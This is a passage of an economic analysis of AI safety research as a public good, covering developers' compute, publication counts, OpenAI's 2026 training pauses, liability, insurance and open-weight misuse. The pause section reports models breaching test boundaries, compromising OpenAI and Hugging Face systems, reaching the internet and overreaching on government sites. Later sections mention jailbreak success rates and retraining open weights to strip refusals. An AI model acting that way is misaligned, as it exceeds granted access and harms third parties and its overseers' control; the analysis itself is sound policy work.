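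Neutrality fails once the poorer developer contributes nothing, which happens at 8–4. If another 2 units then move from the poorer developer to the richer one, the poorer developer has no contribution left to cut, so its private use falls from 4 to 2. The richer developer keeps one of the units and contributes the other, which raises safety to 5. More inequality now increases safety, but it lowers the poorer developer's payoff from 16 to 10.

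Itaya, de Meza and Myles showed in 1997 that inequality of this kind can also raise total welfare. Faias and colleagues explain that, under this result, a small transfer that pushes someone just out of the group of contributors always raises total welfare. In the example, the sum of the payoffs rises from 32 to 35, although the 10–2 split is not better for the developer left with 2 units.

### Which of the five would contribute?

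Suppose the five US developers all put the same weight *a* on safety, and their endowments are the median estimates of their compute for December 2025. OpenAI, which has the largest endowment, would contribute *a* × 1.74 million H100-equivalents if nobody else contributed. Google DeepMind would then contribute only if its endowment were more than (1 − *a*) times OpenAI's. Its endowment is about 0.91 times OpenAI's, so OpenAI is the only contributor if *a* is below about 0.09.

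The same reasoning, one developer at a time, gives the weights at which the others would join.

| Developer | Contributes when the weight on safety is above |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.09 |
| Anthropic | 0.44 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.61 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.83 |

Even a Gini coefficient of 0.19 is enough to stop most of the five developers from contributing. SpaceXAI would contribute only if developers cared about safety so much that a lone developer would spend 83% of its compute on it.

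The figure of 0.09 is fragile because it depends on two estimates that happen to be close. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is about 1.0 to 2.5 million. At the top of that range, DeepMind would be the richest and OpenAI second. At the bottom, Anthropic would be second. In both cases, the weight needed for a second contributor rises to about 0.32. The prediction of a single contributor is therefore more robust than the medians suggest, but which developer that would be depends on the estimate used for DeepMind.

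At a weight of 0.05, only OpenAI would contribute, supplying about 87,000 H100-equivalents of safety research. If the five developers had equal shares of the same total compute, all of them would contribute, but their combined supply would be only about 64,000 because each would rely on the other four. The efficient amount would be about 306,000 in both cases. Inequality therefore increases supply a little, but most of the shortfall remains, and it would be larger if the benefit to the public were counted.

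Cornes and Sandler showed in 2000 that a transfer from noncontributors to a contributor can benefit everyone when there are at least three players. Among these five developers, at a weight of 0.05, a transfer to OpenAI, the richest, would leave the four noncontributors worse off. If each gave OpenAI 1,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI would put 5% of the 4,000, or 200, into safety. Each noncontributor would give up 1,000 units of compute for 200 units of safety, and it values a unit of safety at less than a unit of its own compute, because otherwise it would already be contributing.

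Nobody knows the true weight, but it's probably small. One hint is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. A rougher one is the suggestion in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

### Who actually publishes

The Future of Life Institute has counted the papers on extreme risks that each company published from 2023 to the end of May 2026. The count includes work such as interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for supervising advanced models, but excludes capability research and the reports that accompany new models. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that evaluates AI companies' safety practices, compiled the data up to July 2025, and the institute added the later papers.

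| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's predictions are roughly right for the bottom of this table. SpaceXAI, which had the least compute, published nothing, and Meta published little. But the predictions are wrong for the top, where three companies contributed substantially and rank in the reverse order of their compute. Anthropic published more than twice as many papers per unit of compute as OpenAI, based on their compute in December 2025.

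The easiest fix is to let the weights differ. For example, if OpenAI and DeepMind each put 5% of their compute into shared safety research and Anthropic puts in 6%, solving the best-response formula for the weights gives about 0.13 for OpenAI, 0.14 for DeepMind and 0.18 for Anthropic. Anthropic would only have to care somewhat more about safety than the others or get more out of publishing. The weights are higher than the spending shares because each developer relies partly on the other two.

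The five companies published 39 papers in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Anthropic published nine more than the year before, while OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta together published nine fewer. The model predicts that when one contributor comes to value safety more, the others will contribute less, but that this should only partly offset the increase. The pattern is probably a coincidence. The five companies' compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, which should have raised the total, and the pace of publication picked up again in early 2026.

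DeepMind's decline may have another cause. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found that fewer generative AI papers of all kinds came out in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and note that it has shifted from pure research to building Google's Gemini models.

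Counting papers is a crude way to measure contributions, since a paper may take two people a month or thirty people a year. Labs also publish differently, and *How much of AI labs' research is safety* cautions that adding a paper to an index, as DeepMind does, isn't the same as putting a blog post on a company's front page.

Universities also contribute safety research. Strauss and colleagues collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, a broader category than extreme risks, from January 2020 to March 2025. Six US universities produced 795 of them, and five companies produced 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The model treats all contributions as interchangeable, so it predicts that companies will write fewer papers when universities write more.

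*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) models a pure public good and finds that the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. Real charities have many donors, so Andreoni concludes that the model has little predictive power unless it includes other motives for giving. Five developers are not a large economy, but the model also predicts too few contributors among them, since more publish than a shared low weight can explain. The missing motive could be a private return, such as a better product or reputation.

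### When richer developers gain more from safety

Contributions in the standard model come directly out of wealth. Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2007), in *Wealth inequality and collective action*, model situations where they don't. Their main example is a group of farmers who own different amounts of land and share an irrigation system. Each farmer chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into maintaining it and earns

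*profit = f(w, z) − e*

where *w* is the farmer's land and *z* is the water the farmer gets. Land and water are complements, so water is worth more to a farmer with more land. The water reaching each farmer is *z* = *be* + *cE*, where *E* is everyone's effort combined. If *b* is zero and *c* is positive, irrigation is a pure public good. If both are positive, it's impure. A negative *c* describes a commons, such as a forest, where one person's use harms the others.

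It seems plausible that an AI developer with more compute likewise gains more from shared safety research, because a method that prevents failures is worth more to a company with more models in use. Safety research also fits the model because it needs researchers' time, which a developer can't get from chips alone.

In a simple version of the model, applied to the 12 units, each developer earns the square root of *w* × *E*, where *w* is its endowment and *E* is the total effort. The richer developer adds effort until one more unit earns it only one unit, which happens when *E* is a quarter of its endowment. The poorer developer would stop at a lower total, so it contributes nothing. When each has 6 units, both want the same total effort, and the table is based on the assumption that they share it.

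| Endowments | Shared good *E* | Richer developer's surplus | Poorer developer's surplus | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–6 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 8–4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.83 |
| 9.5–2.5 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.44 | 4.81 |
| 10–2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.24 | 4.74 |
| 12–0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

The amount of the shared good keeps rising with inequality, but total surplus peaks at a compute split of about 8.7–3.3 and then falls. Concentrating compute gives the richer developer more reason to contribute, but that developer gets less out of each extra unit than the poorer one would have. At 9.5–2.5, both developers are better off than at 6–6. Bardhan and colleagues prove that this can happen with public goods in general.

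When several players contribute, total surplus is highest if wealth is equal among contributors and equal among noncontributors, but contributors are richer than noncontributors. Inequality among contributors reduces the total because the returns to wealth diminish. For AI, this would favour having a few evenly matched developers do most of the safety research over having one very large developer do it.

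This result is risky to rely on because it assumes that the players can't trade the private input, whereas SpaceX already rents large amounts of compute to Anthropic and Google. Also, if wealth made safety research more valuable to a developer, OpenAI should publish the most, but it has published fewer papers than either DeepMind or Anthropic.

### An experiment with rich and poor contributors

Experiments can test whether richer people contribute more. In *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, Buckley and Croson (2006) put 36 people into nine groups of four. In each of ten rounds, two members of every group received 25 tokens and the other two received 50, and everyone knew this. Each token a member kept earned that member 1 cent. Each token put in the group account earned half a cent for each of the four members, including the contributor.

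Giving up a token cost the giver half a cent and produced 2 cents for the group, so a purely selfish player would give nothing. If everyone gave everything, each player would earn 75 cents a round, compared with 25 or 50 cents if nobody gave anything.

Players with 25 tokens gave about as much as players with 50. The poorer players gave an estimated 1.6 tokens more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.11). As a share of their tokens, they gave 11 percentage points more, which is far too large a difference to attribute to chance. Contributions fell by about 0.75 tokens per round. Comparing players by accumulated earnings instead of tokens per round gave almost the same results.

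These results contradict both theories that Buckley and Croson tested. If people were altruistic, the rich should have given more tokens, and if people disliked inequality, the rich should have given a larger share of their income. Buckley and Croson suggest that players instead tried to give a fair share, meaning a quarter of the group's total, whatever their income. Consistent with this, players who gave less than the group average in one round raised their contribution in the next by about 0.56 tokens for each token of shortfall, and those above the average cut back similarly.

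This result is limited evidence against the standard model, because the good in the experiment was linear. Each token was worth the same however many the group had already given, so a self-interested person would give nothing, whether rich or poor. Buckley and Croson report that an earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues (1996) used a good with changing returns, which is closer to the model, and found that greater inequality raised total contributions, as Bergstrom, Blume and Varian predicted. Other experiments found the opposite. In Rapoport and Suleiman (1993), groups received the good only if contributions reached a threshold, and unequal groups reached it less often.

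Developers' behaviour fits the fair-share idea in some years but not others. In 2024, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published 11, 11 and 12 papers. In 2025, Anthropic published 20 while the other two published 9 each. SpaceXAI has shown no sign that it feels obliged to match any of them. If a fair-share norm did take hold, it would put pressure on companies that publish little to publish more, but also on a company that publishes far more than its rivals to cut back.

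### Could publishing more make things worse?

Some people who fund or work on AI safety worry that more published research could do harm. One way it could is by leading developers to cut their own safety work. If an outside donor adds one unit of safety research to the 6–6 example, each developer cuts its own contribution by a third of a unit. Safety rises by only a third of a unit, and the other two-thirds goes into private use, which includes training. With a single contributor and a weight of 0.05, 95% of the donation would go into private use, so its main effect would be to speed up the race.

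The calculation assumes that the donor's research perfectly replaces what the company would have done. Funders can avoid much of the problem by funding work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as ambitious new approaches to alignment or ways of verifying an international treaty. Strauss and colleagues found some division of labour like this, with academics now doing nearly all the work on ethics and bias. Companies may have left that field because academics were covering it, or because it didn't help their products.

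Published research can also help rivals directly. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. A competitor that reads such a paper may make its own model both safer and easier to sell. The risk is smaller for tests of dangerous capabilities, which give a rival little to sell.

A related worry is that only cautious developers will adopt safety methods that slow them down. More research would then give them more reasons to delay while reckless developers got ahead. This is a reason to make important safeguards compulsory, and perhaps to fund policy work alongside research. The worry is much weaker for methods that take little time or money to adopt, since even a reckless developer has little reason to refuse them.

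The hardest objection to assess is that research that prevents small, visible failures could delay the response to larger ones, because small failures make companies and governments take the danger more seriously. In the model, a scare would raise the weight on safety. If that weight rose from 0.05 to 0.10 for all five developers, total safety would double from about 87,000 to 175,000 H100-equivalents, an increase few research programmes could match.

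But the argument holds only if the failures stay small. Once a system is capable enough to cause irreversible damage, the first visible failure could be the catastrophe itself, and preventing it is worth more than learning from it. Governments may also fail to act on a warning. And much safety research produces warnings rather than removing them. Many of the AI Safety Fund's grants, for example, pay for evaluations and monitors meant to reveal dangerous behaviour before it does damage.

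## OpenAI's 2026 training pauses: safety that also benefits the developer

Published research helps rivals almost as much as the company that pays for it, but work that keeps an AI system under control protects its own developer first. OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026 to do such work. Because this work benefited both OpenAI and others, the pauses fit the impure public-good model better than the standard one.

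### What OpenAI paused

The first pause followed a test in which OpenAI measured its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models went beyond the intended boundaries and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it.

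On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for slowing down. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous models. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. OpenAI also slowed Astra's release, but the model was out by 11 September.

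The second pause began on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run reached the public internet although it was supposed to have no access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The company announced the wider pause on 25 September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that a few hours earlier OpenAI had disclosed a review of summer incidents in which its agents did more on US government websites than anyone had asked.

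OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, counted from when OpenAI stopped the first run, so most of the paused work probably lost less time.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes changes at three stages. During research, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended, and then monitors it closely. Before public release, the company adds protections against misuse. OpenAI is also working towards "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says some of this documentation should be a condition for continuing any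 frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

### Who paid and who benefited

OpenAI mainly lost time. The two pauses totaled at most about 25 days, not counting the longer hold on the largest run. OpenAI later said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the slowdown had also moved a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, The Deep View reports.

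The pauses themselves may have wasted little compute. Around 11 September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that short of chips could probably use some of those left idle by a training pause. If so, a pause uses up more of a developer's lead than of its endowment. The new monitoring, by contrast, takes extra compute for as long as it runs.

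OpenAI also had a lot to gain. Its models had compromised its own infrastructure, among other things. Altman said the shift towards safety would be worthwhile because it would maintain confidence in how US companies develop AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, makes the commercial argument more directly in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calling strong safeguards part of the infrastructure that widespread adoption requires. Some employees had resigned over safety, and OpenAI presumably had an interest in keeping the rest. TechSpot suspects that political pressure from Senator Bernie Sanders also played a part.

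The outside organisations got protection they didn't pay for. Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion, while the harm to government agencies was much smaller. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no evidence that its website or databases were affected. Both agencies presumably spent staff time investigating. Better containment at OpenAI lowers the chance that they, or anyone else with a website, will have to investigate another incident.

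Rivals could gain up to 25 days on OpenAI. They would also benefit if the pauses prevented a serious accident, which would damage the whole industry's reputation. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been free riding, but it may also have judged its own safeguards correctly, and it was spending on security in other ways. By early September, however, Fortune (2026) was reporting on a pause at Anthropic too, which would have reduced its gain on OpenAI.

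### Taking compute from customers or from research

A pause holds back capability research, while monitoring uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. Gan compares how much safety each adds for the same loss of service to customers. The model covers one developer from the point where AI automates coding to the point where it outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard from then on.

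Taking compute from customers for safety work reduces their service immediately but delays nothing. If the compute comes from capability research instead, better models arrive later, and so does the day when that research is finished and its chips can serve customers. In Gan's baseline, a unit of safety compute reduces hazard by 25% more when it comes from research, because safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives. Whether research is the better source depends on how much is lost through the delay.

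| Source of the extra safety compute | Hazard removed per unit of lost service |
| --- | --- |
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all of its chips | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of its chips | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers causes the same loss as taking it from capability research when customers receive 63.5% of all compute after the research ends. Above that share, taking it from customers causes less loss. Below it, some should come from capability research as well.

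The answer also changes if research starts with more than about 64% of compute. Research is then the cheaper source even if customers could later use every chip. Gan notes that at least 73% of one developer's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which would put it above that threshold. I don't find this decisive, because that spending includes safety research and internal use. Gan also gives a range for Anthropic in which customers' share could be as high as 38%, leaving 62% for everything else, which is below the threshold.

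The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a short pause reduces risk. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. With the same formulas, a complete 25-day pause at the start would cut it to between 72% and 73%, or to about 70% if the developer also moved all its capability compute into safety research for those 25 days. OpenAI's pauses were only partial, and the 75% is an assumption, so the comparison between the two uses of the time is more informative than either number. The comparison supports former OpenAI employee Steven Adler's point to Fortune that companies need to spend the extra time putting serious preventive controls in place.

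### Solving the example with a private return

In Gan's model, a regulator chooses the allocation and the developer has no goals of its own. A developer that chooses for itself also considers what safety does for its business. The 12-unit example can include this by adding a third term to each developer's utility:

*U = ln x + ln G + ln g*

The new term, ln *g*, is the private return on the developer's own contribution. A developer with endowment *w* gains by moving compute into safety until

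*1 ÷ (w − g) = 1 ÷ G + 1 ÷ g*

The left side is the value of one more unit of private use. The right side is the value of one more unit of safety work, which now counts twice, through the shared total and through the private return. In the 6–6 split both developers give the same amount, so *G* is 2*g* and the right side is 3/(2*g*), which gives *g* = 3.6. The unequal splits need a numerical solution because each developer's choice depends on the other's.

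The last two columns of the table show a pure good for comparison, with utility ln *x* + 2 ln *G*.

| Endowments | Contributions, impure good | Total safety | Contributions, pure good | Total safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–6 | 3.6 and 3.6 | 7.2 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| 8–4 | 5.0 and 2.3 | 7.3 | 5 and 1 | 6 |
| 10–2 | 6.5 and 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.7 and 0 | 6.7 |

The smaller developer in the 10–2 split still puts more than half of its 2 units into safety. Its rival's 6.5 units protect it, but they don't repair its product or guard its servers. A developer with this utility always contributes between half and two-thirds of its endowment to safety. It would contribute two-thirds if nobody else contributed. Even if rivals supplied so much safety that adding to the total had no value, it would still spend half on its own safety work and keep the rest for private use.

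As a result, free riding nearly disappears. In the 6–6 split, each developer cuts its contribution by only about 0.07 units when the other adds one, compared with half a unit in the earlier example without a private return.

This result follows partly from using logarithms, which make the first small amount of a developer's own safety work extremely valuable. If the private return were a fixed amount per unit, as in Cornes and Sandler's model, a small developer could still stop contributing once its rivals supplied enough. A more cautious conclusion is that a private return makes a developer less likely to stop contributing.

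The levels of safety are even less reliable. Total safety in the three splits rises from 4, 4 and 5 units in the original pure-good example to 7.2, 7.3 and 7.6 with a private return, but the private return doesn't explain the whole increase. Adding ln *g* also makes developers care more about safety relative to private use. The pure good in the table corrects for that by counting *G* twice, and the gap shrinks. But nobody knows how large the private return is, and the model gives it the same weight as the other terms only for convenience. The direction of the changes can still be compared. Total safety never falls as inequality grows in either case, and the smaller developer keeps contributing only when there is a private return.

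Warr's neutrality result also fails slightly here, since moving 2 units from one developer to the other, starting from the 6–6 split, raises total safety from 7.2 to 7.3. The richer developer has received most of its private return, so it behaves more like a contributor to a pure good and puts more of each extra unit into safety. At 8–4, if total safety stayed the same, the larger developer would put about 0.74 of an extra unit into safety, and the smaller one would reduce its safety contribution by about 0.63 if it lost a unit.

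### Which safety work pays for itself

Reliability probably has the largest private return. A developer loses sales when its model deletes a customer's files or invents facts, and the customer knows which developer is responsible. Security against theft comes close, because a model's parameters are among the most valuable things a developer owns.

The Hugging Face incident showed that a model that escapes a test can damage its developer's own systems on the way out, which made containment look less like a favour to outsiders. Rivals seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Fortune reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026 and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute in December 2025, so its response fits the prediction that developers with smaller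 endowments still contribute when safety protects them too. This is only one case, and Anthropic might have acted for other reasons.

Other safety work benefits its developer very little. Research on how to control much more capable future models may help whichever company builds them, which may not be the one that funded the research. Studying slow harms that spread across millions of people also brings the developer little benefit, since few of those people will ever trace the harm to a particular model. Reporting incidents can even leave a developer worse off, because other developers learn from the report while the company that publishes it gets the bad publicity.

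A disclosure law could change that last incentive. Lehane supports requiring developers to notify an organisation promptly if a model gets around its security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. A company that has to tell its victims about an intrusion has more reason to prevent one. The rule would clearly cover a case like Hugging Face's. It probably wouldn't have covered the incidents at the two agencies, since neither reported harm to protected systems or loss of confidential information. OpenAI did warn both agencies, however.

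### Harms the developer wouldn't pay for

Legal liability turns some harm to outsiders into a cost for the developer. If Hugging Face could recover its losses in court, OpenAI would have a financial reason to protect Hugging Face as well as itself. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when liability works this way for frontier AI and when insurance could improve on it. Trout argues that companies already have good reasons to prevent small accidents and accidents involving their products, because these bring market penalties as well as legal ones. Such penalties are much weaker for catastrophes that harm people outside the market.

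Part of the problem is that a developer may be what lawyers call judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer is worth 50 and can afford one of two precautions, each costing 2. One removes a 10% chance of an accident that would do 40 in damage. The other removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do 10,000.

| Accident prevented | Expected damage to everyone | Expected cost to the developer |
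| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 1% chance of 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 |

The second precaution prevents 25 times as much expected damage, but the developer would choose the first. The developer can't lose more than the 50 it has, so its expected loss from the catastrophe is only 1% of 50, or 0.5. It wouldn't buy the second precaution even if it could afford both.

The main limit on relying on private returns is that, although they keep developers contributing, they also steer the money towards accidents the developer would have to pay for. OpenAI's new controls are mostly what one would expect a self-interested company to buy after an embarrassing intrusion. They could also help against larger dangers, because a system that can halt a model within 35 seconds might stop a serious escape as well as a minor one. But a company that spends a lot on containment may still spend far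 too little on the risks that matter most to everyone else.

Besides the spillover of benefits to competitors, Trout identifies other reasons why developers underspend on safety research. The research has high upfront costs, and a race for market share favours work on capabilities. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident, so they may underestimate even the risks they would have to pay for.

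Insurance could help with the judgment-proof problem. If the developer in the example had to carry 1,000 of insurance, an insurer that understood the risk would charge about 10 for the 1% chance of catastrophe. The developer could avoid that charge by spending 2 on the precaution. Insurers can also inspect a company, refuse to cover it unless it meets certain standards, or fund safety research.

An obvious objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays for the damage. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks and prices outweigh that effect. Insurers have sometimes failed at this by underpricing risks to win customers or encouraging superficial compliance. A developer also has little reason to buy cover for damage it could never pay for.

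Trout therefore favours a narrow legal mandate. It would encourage the few leading developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, that covers only catastrophic risks. Pure captives, which are insurers that a single company owns to insure itself, wouldn't satisfy the mandate. Because a shared insurer would bear losses at every member, it should also have a reason to fund safety research that benefits all of them. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company didn't fund the research.

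Setting the premium would be the hardest part, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to base it on. A premium that is far too low would let developers feel covered without making them any more careful. Insurance also can't cover the catastrophe in Gan's model, a permanent loss of human control over AI, because there might be no court or insurer left to settle a claim.

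## Open-weight models and misuse: safety set by the least protected model

Developers wouldn't pay for most of the harm from misuse, since the victims of a cyberattack or a deliberate epidemic are rarely their customers. They try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, screening what users ask for, and banning users who keep trying. But somebody who wants help with an attack needs only one capable model that will give it. If four developers block requests for malware and a fifth doesn't, the attacker can use the fifth's model. Protection against misuse is therefore close to a weakest-link good, like the dykes on Anarchia.

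The least protected model is usually an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer that keeps its model closed and sells access online can watch for misuse, improve its filters or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because copies can run on private machines that nobody monitors.

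### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open model's score on an index of general ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score was level with that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model came out. The 64-day figure matters more for misuse because closed models had offered this level of ability for that long before anyone could download it.

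The lag in hacking ability is longer. In July 2026 AISI put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The newest test, reported in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three simulated computer networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked them about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June, which implies a lag of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July while open models have become more capable.

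| Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General, Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| General, Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |
| Hacking, AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) and V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6–7 months |
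| Hacking, AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | about 5 months |

These numbers depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, so the lag in general ability is probably longer than the table suggests.

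Amazon's place in the table shows that a developer with a very large endowment can still be a laggard.

### Safeguards that users can remove

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release. According to the center's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). It was much more helpful when testers didn't state a malicious purpose. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models in the test, though less often than other Chinese models.

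Later tests of Chinese models had similar results. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the government tests of other Chinese models found similar weaknesses.

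All these tests measure what a user can get from a model by prompting it. A user who has the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, which costs a few thousand dollars in compute according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Even an open model that refused every dangerous request in a test would therefore offer little protection against a determined attacker. Whether a model is open or closed matters more than how careful its developer is.

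Restricting only the leading developer's model accomplishes less when anyone can download a lagging developer's model. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a jailbreak took Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, offline for about two weeks in June 2026. The government then let roughly 100 vetted US organisations use it again. The same month, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which SecureWorld describes as a match for Mythos at finding bugs. That comparison overstates GLM-5.2's hacking ability, since it scored 21% on CAISI's test of building exploits, against 57% for Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model.

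### Chinese open models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

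IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and estimates that replacing one of them would take six months. Three companies are too few to show how common such use is across the economy, and spending data can't show it either, because Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing.

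A private return can keep a developer contributing to safety, but a developer earns less of that return when its users pay nothing. Airbnb would notice if a model gave its guests wrong answers and might switch to another, but it has no commercial reason to care whether a stranger can retrain the same model to help with an attack.

Developers of open models may also have less to spend. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about 1/125 of OpenAI's, and Chinese developers in general have far less compute than American ones. But Z.ai can raise money from investors, since its shares were worth $65 billion in July 2026.

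### Solving the weakest-link example

In the 12-unit example with *a* = 0.5, each developer again ranks outcomes by *x* × *G*, but *G* is now the smaller of the two contributions. If both developers contribute the same level *m*, a developer with endowment *w* gets a payoff of

*(w − m) × m*

As on Anarchia, any contribution above *m* is wasted. Contributing less than *m* frees compute but lowers safety for both developers. A developer gains from this only if *m* is more than half of *w*, since (*w* − *m*) × *m* is largest when *m* is half of *w*. So any common contribution from zero up to half the laggard's endowment is an equilibrium. For other weights, the highest equilibrium contribution is *a* times the laggard's endowment.

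The table shows the best equilibrium for each split.

| Endowments | Highest safety level | Private use | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–6 | 3 | 3 and 3 | 9 and 9 |
| 8–4 | 2 | 6 and 2 | 12 and 4 |
| 10–2 | 1 | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 |

As inequality increases, safety falls from 3 to 2 to 1, whereas it stayed at 4 and then rose to 5 when safety was the sum of contributions. A leader with 10 units would contribute 5 if the laggard matched it, but the laggard has only 2.

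These levels are ceilings, and Cornes and Hartley's doubts about whether players settle at the top apply to developers too.

At a weight of 0.05, the ceiling for each of the five US developers would be 5% of SpaceXAI's compute, or about 31,000 H100-equivalents. All five could contribute that much in equilibrium, whereas only OpenAI contributed when safety was the sum of contributions. Adding a sixth developer with less compute than SpaceXAI would lower the ceiling for everyone.

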